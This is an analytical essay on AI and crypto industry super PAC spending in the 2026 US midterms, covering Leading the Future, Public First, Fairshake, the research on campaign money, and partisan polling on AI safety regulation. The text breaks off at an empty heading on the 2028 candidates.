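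It is very hard to measure how well such threats work. Researchers can count the bills legislators introduce but not the ones they quietly drop, and a senator who never mentions AI may be frightened or just uninterested. This allows both donors and their critics to exaggerate the donors' power.

### Ads about other subjects

Voters who see a single-issue group's ads often can't tell what the issue is. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future paid for one ad that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA," and another that called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior." Public First, the rival network that Anthropic backs, also ran ads that supported or criticized Trump depending on the audience. None of these ads mentioned AI.

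Running ads about other issues makes sense for a group that wants to influence politicians on AI, even though it looks cynical. An ad has to move voters, and most of them choose a candidate for reasons other than AI. Politicians learn who paid for the ad from the press and public filings, so they still get the message about AI. But ads about immigration, for example, win no public support for the group's AI policy, and a candidate who wins because of them has promised voters nothing about AI.

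Funding both parties is practical too. A federal law on AI will probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and control of Congress changes often. Most House seats are also safe for one party, so the primary is the only election their holders fear. A group that worked only with Republicans would have trouble threatening a Democrat in Manhattan.

### Fairshake in 2024 and 2026

Coinbase, Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto company Ripple provided most of Fairshake's early money. In 2024 the group spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California who had criticized the industry. Porter lost the primary. Fairshake then spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democratic chair of the Banking Committee, and about $10 million each to elect two other Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego.

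After Brown lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). That was a bold claim, since Trump carried Ohio by 11 points and Brown lost by less than four. Even so, it could threaten other politicians if they believed it. In the summer of 2025 Congress passed the crypto industry's first major federal law, on stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar), and 18 Democratic senators voted for it. Some may have done so out of fear of Fairshake, but Trump and Republican leaders also wanted the law, and Democrats had been negotiating over similar bills before Fairshake spent anything.

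Brown ran again in 2026, for the seat that JD Vance had left, and won although the industry spent $64 million to stop him, more than it had spent when he lost in 2024. This suggests that the national mood mattered more than the money, although the two races also had different Republican candidates and Trump was on the ballot only in 2024.

Fairshake nevertheless told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White, a critic of crypto and AI companies who tracks their political spending, divided the races by how competitive they were.

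| Count | Races | Wins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake, all races | 93 | 86 | 92% |
| White, clear or likely favorites | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| White, competitive races | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| White, both groups together | 92 | 84 | 91% |

The totals differ by one race and two wins, which is too little to matter. A few races may still have been undecided, or a candidate may have dropped out. The 74 favorites would almost certainly have won without Fairshake, so their wins are not evidence of its power. Fairshake won ten of the competitive races, little more than half, and only one of those ten was a general election, in Nebraska. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported candidates who lost.

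White calls the donations to favorites "padding." They probably help donors gain access, because a representative who is certain to be in Congress next year is worth knowing, but a win rate doesn't measure access.

Crypto groups did better in primaries. Of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million was on the winning side. Their losses included $10.3 million spent against Juliana Stratton, who went on to win a Senate seat in Illinois. White's *Election results*, which covers crypto and AI money together, also shows a higher success rate by race than by dollar. The groups got the primary result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats (91%), but 28% of their primary money was on the losing side.

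### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future took its tactics and some of its staff from Fairshake's crypto campaign, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had worked for Fairshake and for prominent New York Democrats. The other, Zac Moffatt, was Mitt Romney's digital director and runs the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, according to Fortune (2025). At its launch, the group threatened negative ads against candidates whose policies would "stifle innovation" or help China, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

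Public First started a few months later to counter it.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, and employees of several AI companies |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

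Reports differ on how much Leading the Future raised. Sataua lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and $25 million from the Brockmans, for a total of $75 million. Koltai and Fox News give $125 million. The lower figure fits the other numbers better, because the main committee had spent about $52 million by early November and ended the campaign with just over $20 million left. The higher figure may include pledges that donors never paid.

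Anthropic had given $40 million by November to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the Public First network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. Koltai found that Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs, but outsiders cannot check whose money that was. Even if Public First Action kept to Anthropic's condition, a large gift for other work frees up the rest of its money for elections.

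Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's findings. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

The group's leaders thought their strategy was working. In the spring of 2026, Moffatt told Fox News that early success in primaries had let the group support more "pro-innovation candidates who understand the need for a national regulatory framework on AI." It had spent over $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a Democratic primary in Illinois, and $1.4 million on four Texas Republicans who all won their primaries or reached a runoff. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson, told Axios that the group was building "a deep bench" of allies in Congress (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*).

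That plan is sensible, because the winner of a primary in a safe district may stay in Congress for decades and may remember who helped. But the group tended to back strong candidates, including two whom Trump had endorsed, so its list of primary winners, like Fairshake's, is weak evidence that its support changed the results.

### The New York primary

The group's first big target was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. In November 2025, it announced that it would try to keep him out of Congress. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The race became the most expensive House primary of the cycle, with over $40 million in outside spending.

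Leading the Future spent a little more than $8 million against Bores. Sataua puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, while Rogelberg counts $19 million from all the groups that favor safety rules. Sledge's total for the two main opposing networks is $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of Sataua's figures, probably because the two reporters counted different committees or stopped counting on different dates.

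On June 23, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. That night, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He also promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores, and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Leading the Future's target, Bores, lost, but Lasher had been the favorite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the attacks had helped Bores by making him better known. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny. The attacks may have both raised his profile and cost him votes. Nobody can separate the effect of $8 million in attacks from that of roughly twice as much in support.

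The effect on other politicians matters more for AI policy but is less certain. A state legislator watching the race would have seen that writing an AI safety law can bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising, but also even more money in support. No Democrat who criticized crypto in 2024 could have expected that. A candidate with little money or name recognition might even welcome becoming a target.

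### South Carolina and the safe seats

The AI networks spent much less in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and about $10 million by the end, mostly on safe seats. These are the competitive races in which Sataua reports exact sums:

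| Race | Network | Candidate | Spent in support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First | Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
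| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |

Part of the money for Graham came from Building the Future, a related super PAC that promotes data centers. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, mocked Graham as "Data Center Darline" for this support and won 51.1% to 46.7%. The race accounts for 6% of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent in the cycle, so Sledge's 5% presumably leaves it out. South Carolina usually elects Republicans comfortably, so a race-rating service could reasonably have considered the race safe until late in the campaign.

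The money may have hurt Graham by giving Andrews something to attack. But Republicans lost seats across the country, including in many races with no money from AI companies, so Graham's defeat is weak evidence that AI money hurts the candidates it is meant to help.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centers and AI, and other observers agreed that this was why they avoided close races. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future even spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. The original threat is much weaker if a politician can sponsor such a bill and still receive the industry's help.

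A less dramatic explanation is that a group that wants allies in both parties has good reason to stay out of the few races that decide which party controls Congress. If it helps a Republican win a seat that Democrats badly need, every Democrat has a reason to resent the group.

### Reconciling the totals

Published figures on AI spending look contradictory mainly because they cover different dates and groups.

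| Sum | Period | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $50 million | To late June 2026 | All AI super PACs: $22 million from the industry side, nearly $28 million from the safety side | Rogelberg |
| $50.7 million | Primaries | Leading the Future and Public First only | Sledge |
| $28.4 million | To mid-October | Leading the Future and its affiliates, spending on races | Hashim and Irwin |
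| About $52 million | To early November | Payments by Leading the Future's main committee, including $40 million to its own two arms | Koltai |
| $79 million | Whole cycle | All AI super PACs, House and Senate races | Sataua |

The $52 million and the $28.4 million overlap because the main committee funds its arms, which buy the ads. The industry side raised more, but the safety side had spent more by June, mostly on Bores. White's figure of $250 million for crypto and AI together is consistent with these numbers, since crypto groups spent about $170 million.

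### Protest at OpenAI and Conway's regret

Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were supposed to give Leading the Future $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They paid the first half but not the second, as *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) recounts, drawing on reporting by the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI itself had kept out of such spending. Hadas Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that when Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift in February, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told staff that OpenAI would not make similar donations because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. But many employees saw Brockman's donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. On June 1 the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), in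 which it called the donation personal and said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI."

About ten days later, Brockman wrote to employees on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become, and that he had no plans to give more. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits pressure from staff. The timing supports this, because he wrote before the New York primary and so was not reacting to the result. In July, OpenAI employees pledged over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, an opposing super PAC that also claimed some credit for his decision.

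The employees' donations were less than 1% of the $25 million that Brockman withheld. The employees had power because they worked at the company and AI researchers are hard to replace. Andreessen and Horowitz, who have no comparable workforce to satisfy, kept funding the group.

Ron Conway, the Democratic investor who supported Leading the Future at its launch, also had second thoughts. In October Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said Conway regretted giving it money. Conway had also broken with Fairshake in August 2024 because it was going to support Sherrod Brown's Republican opponent (Gerut, 2024, *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies*). A donor who is loyal to a party is likely to be unhappy in a group that has to attack some of that party's members to be credible.

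Democratic campaign workers also made it politically riskier to accept help. About 100 of them signed an open letter in September asking party leaders to reject Leading the Future's money, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. If Democrats come to see the group's support as an embarrassment, the group will have nothing to offer them, though it can still punish them. Hashim and Irwin found that the group received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

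### What research has found about political money

Political scientists have good evidence that donors get more access to officials. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a liberal advocacy group that emailed 191 congressional offices to ask for meetings about a bill. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns, but the researchers randomly chose whether each email described them as local donors or only as local constituents. Senior officials, such as members of Congress and their chiefs of staff, made themselves available three to four times as often when the email mentioned donations.

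Chance determined which offices received which email, so nothing else can easily explain the difference. The experiment measured who got a meeting, not whether the meeting changed anyone's vote. The attendees were also ordinary donors, while someone who can spend $25 million presumably has no trouble getting a meeting.

Money seems to be much less effective at changing how people vote in a general election. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of campaign contact's average effect on candidate choice is zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people months ahead, but the effect had usually faded by election day. Campaigns did better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels.

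Most of those experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits. Few tested television, where super PACs spend much of their money. Later work by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that television ads do move some votes, and more of them in races for Congress than for president. So a big advertising campaign probably has a small effect on average, but that can be enough to decide a close race.

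These findings suggest that AI and crypto groups were right to concentrate on primaries, whatever the public thought of them. They also fit crypto's record, which was respectable in contested primaries and poor in contested general elections. They imply that incumbents in general elections have less to fear from hostile ads than many of them believe. In the example of the 20 senators, the 6-point loss would be an overestimate, and the threat would work only while the senators believed the estimate.

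*Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), by Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch, tested whether companies benefit financially from their PACs' campaign contributions. It compared a company's share price when a candidate its PAC had supported narrowly won with the price when such a candidate narrowly lost. It also tracked share prices as the expected outcome of Senate races changed during the campaign. If companies were buying valuable favors, their shares should have risen when their candidates won, but the study found no sign of this.

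The result is a reason to doubt that companies simply buy policy, but it applies poorly to groups such as Fairshake. A company PAC can give a candidate only a few thousand dollars per election, while a super PAC can spend $64 million on a single race. The method would also miss a successful threat. If both candidates are afraid to regulate an industry, it makes no difference to the industry which of them wins, so its share prices won't move with the election outcome.

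The research therefore suggests that donors' influence is fairly limited. They can get a hearing and sometimes swing a primary. They may also be able to keep politicians quiet about a subject that few voters follow, as was roughly true of crypto in 2024. As Culpepper's work on quiet politics would predict, the threat of donor spending is less effective once voters care about the subject. That probably explains the difference between the crypto campaign and Leading the Future's better than any mistake by Leading the Future's strategists.

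### The safety groups' claims of victory

After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Politico that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of Leading the Future.

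Calvin may be right about the fear, but the election results don't show that the safety groups won anything themselves. They spent the most on Bores, who lost. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. In Florida, Public First's Republican arm spent more than three times as much on Singer as its rival spent on Moskowitz, and Singer lost by five points.

Safety groups also benefited from the national swing. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that by late October, groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Because Republicans lost both chambers that year, the defeats of Republicans these groups opposed are weak evidence of their influence, as are the victories of favorites Fairshake supported. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends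 against Senate Republicans* (Ashley Gold, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on ads against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Husted lost despite $64 million in spending on the other side, so there is little reason to credit his defeat to a share of that $2.5 million.

The industry groups were more evenhanded on this measure. Rouhandeh counts $18.5 million spent on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. So in the general election, the industry side behaved more like a single-issue donor than much of the safety side did.

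The best argument for the safety groups is that a politician who sponsors an AI safety bill can now expect someone to pay for a defense, which makes the opposing threat less frightening even if nobody spends a dollar. Public First can have this effect without winning elections, but it has to keep enough money available, and much of its money comes from one company with a commercial interest in how Congress writes the rules.

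### Plans for 2028

Leading the Future still has over $20 million, and its richest donors could replace in a day what it has spent. Hashim and Irwin, who favor regulation and had been predicting trouble for the group, expect it to regroup with a "much more partisan" plan for 2028. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, which suggests that OpenAI, at least, will not rush to fund a second attempt.

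The industry is moving some of its effort to local politics. OpenAI is one of the backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, which plans to work with local officials on data center standards, starting in 2027, and to prevent bans on building data centers. According to Yildirim, the alliance will focus on states such as Texas, Georgia and Ohio.

The safety side is growing and becoming more varied. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who was running for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. The Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organizers founded and tech workers fund, reported $1.65 million in new donations the same month and had spent $1.2 million opposing Leading the Future's candidates. Tomorrow Together is also Democratic, and Public First is the only one of the three with an arm for Republicans.

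If Leading the Future becomes a mainly Republican group, it will lose most of its influence over Democrats, who will expect it to oppose them whatever they do about AI. Republicans will have more to fear, since the group could spend all its money in their primaries. A Republican senator who wanted to co-sponsor a safety bill would then need the backing of a group that can spend money defending Republicans, and most of the new safety groups are not set up to do that.

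## Whether AI safety can stay nonpartisan

Advocates of AI safety rules have usually presented them as a cause for both parties. That became harder in September 2026, when President Trump denounced a "conspiracy" against AI while Democrats across the country were campaigning against the tech industry. Most voters in both parties still want safeguards, so the cause remains more nonpartisan among voters than among politicians.

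### Four meanings of "nonpartisan"

"Nonpartisan" can mean that voters of both parties agree, that the parties' leaders agree, that factions within both parties agree, or that advocates refuse to take sides. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Voters in both parties can agree on a policy even when their leaders are divided over it. For years, large majorities of Democrats and Republicans have told pollsters that everyone who buys a gun should pass a background check. But when the Senate voted in April 2013 on extending the checks, the proposal got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed, and only four Republicans supported it.

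Party leaders can agree on a bill and still fail to win enough of their members' votes. In September 2008, President Bush, both presidential candidates and the leaders of both parties in the House supported the $700 billion bank rescue. The House rejected it anyway, 228 to 205, then passed a revised version four days later.

Sometimes factions in both parties work together against their leaders. In 2013, 94 House Republicans and 111 Democrats voted to stop the National Security Agency from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. President Obama and the top House leaders of both parties opposed the measure, which failed by 12 votes.

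Finally, advocates can stay neutral on an issue that divides the parties. Citizens' Climate Lobby, which campaigns for a fee on carbon, has sought support from members of both parties since 2007, even as climate change became one of the widest partisan divides in the country.

At the end of 2026, voters of both parties broadly agree on what AI safety rules should achieve, though they agree less on what to give up for them. Party leaders disagree. Support in Congress is cross-partisan, with factions in both parties backing safety rules without their leaders' agreement. Some advocates, such as Public First, have an arm for each party, while others work only for Democrats.

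### How an issue becomes partisan

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains why party leaders often divide before voters do. Most people have little time for politics, so they pick up many of their opinions from politicians and commentators they already trust. When the leaders of both parties agree on a policy, the people who follow the news most closely support it most, whatever their party. When the leaders disagree, these people divide most sharply. In 1964, well-informed liberals and conservatives both tended to support the Vietnam War. By 1970, after prominent liberals turned against it, well-informed liberals mostly opposed the war, while well-informed conservatives still supported it.

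An elite cue is a signal from a party leader that shows supporters which position belongs to their side. Supporters have to notice the cue before it can affect them. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people during a campaign. In 2000, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions, and Al Gore opposed the idea. Many voters learned this only during the campaign. They then tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already preferred, and few switched candidates over the issue.

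Geoffrey Cohen's experiments in *Party over Policy* (2003) show how strong the effect can be. Students read about a proposed welfare program that paid a family with one child either about $800 or about $250 a month. Without further information, liberal students preferred the generous program and conservative students the strict one. When Cohen told them which party's House members supported the program, students followed their own party, even if that meant conservatives endorsed the generous program and liberals the strict one. They still believed they had judged the program on its content.

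Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found something similar with Trump in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues, so the researchers could truthfully attribute either kind of position to him. Republicans became more willing to support a liberal policy when they read that Trump supported it. People who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him.

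Arguments can still persuade people who know their party leader's position, however. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) gave several thousand Americans arguments on 24 policy issues that contradicted the position of their own party's leader, either Trump or Joe Biden. The arguments persuaded people about as well when the researchers also told them where the leader stood. If that holds for AI, hearing a good explanation of the risk could still persuade a Republican voter who has also heard Trump dismiss it.

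In the last step, primary voters punish politicians who keep the old position. Bob Inglis, a Republican representative from South Carolina, accepted climate science and proposed a tax on carbon. He lost his 2010 primary runoff with 29% of the vote. Inglis had also voted for the bank rescue, so climate was only part of the reason he lost. But if other Republicans believed it was the reason, that was enough to make them more careful about climate.

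### What Democratic and Republican voters want

An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted September 24–28, 2026, found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties chose "too quickly." About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and the parties hardly differed on this (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

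The size of the gap between the parties depends heavily on the question. The table adds three other sets of figures. The first is from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters. The second is from a Politico poll, cited by Hashim and colleagues, that asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. The third set is older and comes from the Pew Research Center, as reported in its *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) and in a Mahoning Matters news report.

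| Answer | When asked | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI "almost certain" to destroy humanity (Harris and Trump voters) | September 2026 | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Prioritize safety over innovation | September 15–16, 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Some or a lot of trust in the US to regulate AI effectively | March 24–30, 2025 | 36% | 54% | 18 |
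| AI is developing too quickly | September 24–28, 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | September 15–16, 2026 | 4% | 40% | 36 |

Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answers about the danger of AI, but very different ones about Trump or a government he runs. This is roughly what one would expect early in the process that Zaller and Lenz describe. Among the questions about AI itself, the one about speed had the widest partisan gap, perhaps because Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown two weeks earlier.

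These attitudes have already changed once. Pew Research Center found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI between 2021 and 2025, but that the difference had disappeared by June 2025. Democrats therefore had no long-standing reputation as the more worried party when their candidates began to attack the industry.

Agreement weakens when pollsters mention China. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters whether to develop AI carefully to manage risks to the country or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025) reports that eight in ten chose careful development, though Republicans were somewhat more willing to advance rapidly. In another poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, 60% of the electorate wanted to slow down to make sure AI was safe, "even if that means China gets ahead of us." Respondents to Politico's September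 poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Goddard (2026) adds in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters put particular weight on keeping the lead.

These results can all be accurate. People want both safety and to stay ahead of China, and when a poll question makes them choose, their answers reflect which one the wording emphasizes more. A politician who wants to turn Republican voters against safety rules therefore has a better chance by arguing about China than by denying that AI is dangerous.

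Voters also support regulation in general terms. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in mid-September that 64% of likely voters thought the government needed to regulate AI, while 26% wanted to leave it to the free market. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new rules and thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough. A poll for the news site Transformer's series on the 2028 election found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. These polls don't show that voters support audits of frontier models, because a respondent who wants "regulation" may be thinking about layoffs, which worried AP-NORC's respondents about as much as losing control of AI did.

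### Which party voters trust on AI

A party owns an issue when the public habitually trusts that party more than the other to handle it. Republicans have long owned national security, and Democrats have long owned health care. Polls from 2026 conflict on which party the public trusts more on AI.

The polls conflict partly because pollsters offered different answer options. In April, voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI by 51% to 46%, a difference within the margin of error, and hardly anyone chose neither party, according to Fox News (2026). When AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer, 39% chose it, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. In an NBC News poll in early March, a third of voters called both parties inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

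The September polls also disagree about which party leads on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans had a small advantage, their only good news on any issue in the survey. A week later, Rasmussen found a significant Democratic advantage. *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on September 29, put Democrats ahead on AI by 42% to 29%. Differences in method are at least as likely to explain these results as a two-week shift against Republicans caused by Trump's attack on AI's critics, since AP-NORC found almost a tie in late September.

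Quinnipiac asked the same question about seven issues, which makes it possible to compare AI with the rest.

| Issue | Democratic lead in points | Chose neither party |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 24 | 14% |
| Cost of living | 13 | 14% |
| Artificial intelligence | 13 | 29% |
| Corruption in government | 12 | 22% |
| International conflicts | 8 | 12% |
| The economy | 6 | 10% |
| Immigration | 3 | 9% |

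In the same poll, voters wanted Democrats to win the House by 12 points, 51% to 39%. The party's lead on AI was about as large as this general lead, while its lead on health care was twice as large. Many respondents were probably naming the party they liked better that autumn. AI also had the highest share of voters who chose neither party, so opinions could change most easily on that issue.

Voters wanted AI rules much more than they trusted either party to write them. Quinnipiac reported that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but only 42% thought Democrats would handle AI better.

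### AI's weight in the 2026 vote

Few voters named AI as their main issue in November 2026. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined. In a ranking by the Democratic pollster David Shor, cited by Hashim and colleagues, AI came 22nd, about level with crime.

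AI looks much more important when polls ask other questions. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, published on Election Day, in which 42% of registered voters called limiting data center construction very important or the most important issue. These results differ because a voter can have several major factors but only one main issue. Voters who oppose data centers also do not necessarily support safety rules.

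Supporters of regulation have drawn stronger conclusions. Trahan wrote that it was "obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won." In *A generative election* (2026), Merchant, a critic of the industry, listed data centers, AI and tech oligarchs among the biggest losers, and quoted a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had aired ads against tech or data centers. Many of those Democrats won, but so did Democrats generally, and PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes the result largely to voters' exhaustion with Trump.

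The exit polls are a better test of whether AI policy changed many votes. If it had, many Republicans who disliked data centers should have voted against their party. Most Republicans opposed having one built near them, CBS News found, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Voters who opposed data centers favored Democrats overall, so the issue may have helped Democrats in close races, but it evidently did not outweigh party loyalty for most people.

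The result means that voters would accept AI regulation from a new Congress but are not demanding it. A senator is unlikely to lose an election for voting either for or against audits. Leaders can also change voters' opinions more easily when the issue is a low priority. A Republican who cares a little about AI and a great deal about immigration has no reason to leave Trump over AI, and is more likely to change their view on AI to match his.

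That could change by 2028. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote the day after the election that AI would be the number-one issue of the presidential race. In *Special Edition*, Lehane (2026) compares the moment to 1932, when industrialization had left millions of people feeling powerless, but concedes that the questions that will define the campaign may not yet be in view. OpenAI has an interest in being at the center of national politics on its own terms. According to Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 81% of voters surveyed called it essential or important for candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, though that is easy to say in a survey.

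### Trump's "conspiracy" and the signals from each party

On September 12, 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown. More than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a similar statement, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned with a widely shared warning about AI getting out of control. Trump responded the next day in Ireland. "We can put up guardrails," he told reporters, but "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, Wall Street Journal).

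Later that week Trump went further, writing that "there is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. This was a clear elite cue, in which Trump signaled to Republicans that worrying about AI was something their opponents did and linked that worry to disloyalty. Trump's adviser David Sacks and others in Silicon Valley made the accusation more specific, claiming that Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that Republicans regard as hostile to the industry. Coxon denied the claim.

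Many Republican voters do not seem to have picked up the cue at first. *Trump and AI*, a survey conducted on September 15 and 16, found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were unsure. Only 42% thought he put innovation ahead of safety, while 28% thought he put safety first. In Lenz's account, supporters adopt a leader's position after they learn what it is, so these Republicans may still adopt Trump's. The survey used an online panel, which is less reliable than a random sample, but its overall result is close to AP-NORC's. Among all respondents except those who were unsure, 27% approved of Trump on AI in one poll and 32% in the other.

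Republican politicians sent voters mixed signals. In *Trump sees the China threat*, Representative Brian Babin of Texas had argued in July that the race with China depended on "smart policy, not government control" (Babin, 2026, introduction). But Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said after the companies' appeal that "we must slow down development of AI," and Senator Susan Collins of Maine called for a balance between its promise and its risks. Both were in close elections. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, the co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, wrote an essay for Transformer titled *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*. The title accepts Trump's goal but makes safety a condition, which is probably the easiest way for a Republican to support safety rules without openly contradicting the president.

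Conservative writers are divided too. In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, in The American Conservative, Nicastro (2026) treats a political response to AI as increasingly urgent. Doescher (2026) sides with Trump in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, in the Washington Examiner. The article's summary criticizes Democrats for having "marched in lockstep" behind the leaders of the AI labs.

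That complaint matters as the tech industry returns towards the Democrats. Populist Republicans distrust large technology companies, and some are willing to regulate AI as a result. But when the largest developers ask for rules and then befriend Democrats, these Republicans can come to distrust the rules too. Vice President JD Vance has already said that the companies' requests for oversight feel like a "Trojan horse."

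Democratic leaders have signaled support for regulation more consistently, but less specifically. Obama wrote in September that "voluntary standards made by a handful of tech companies won't be enough." But most of the campaign was about data centers, electricity bills and the power of rich men rather than frontier models.

In the states, AI attracted interest from both parties before national leaders took sides. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 states had set up committees to study it, more states than either party controls. The 18 committees that had published reports generally emphasized AI's benefits more than its risks. The frontier safety laws look more partisan, since California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they enacted them.

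### The likely candidates of 2028

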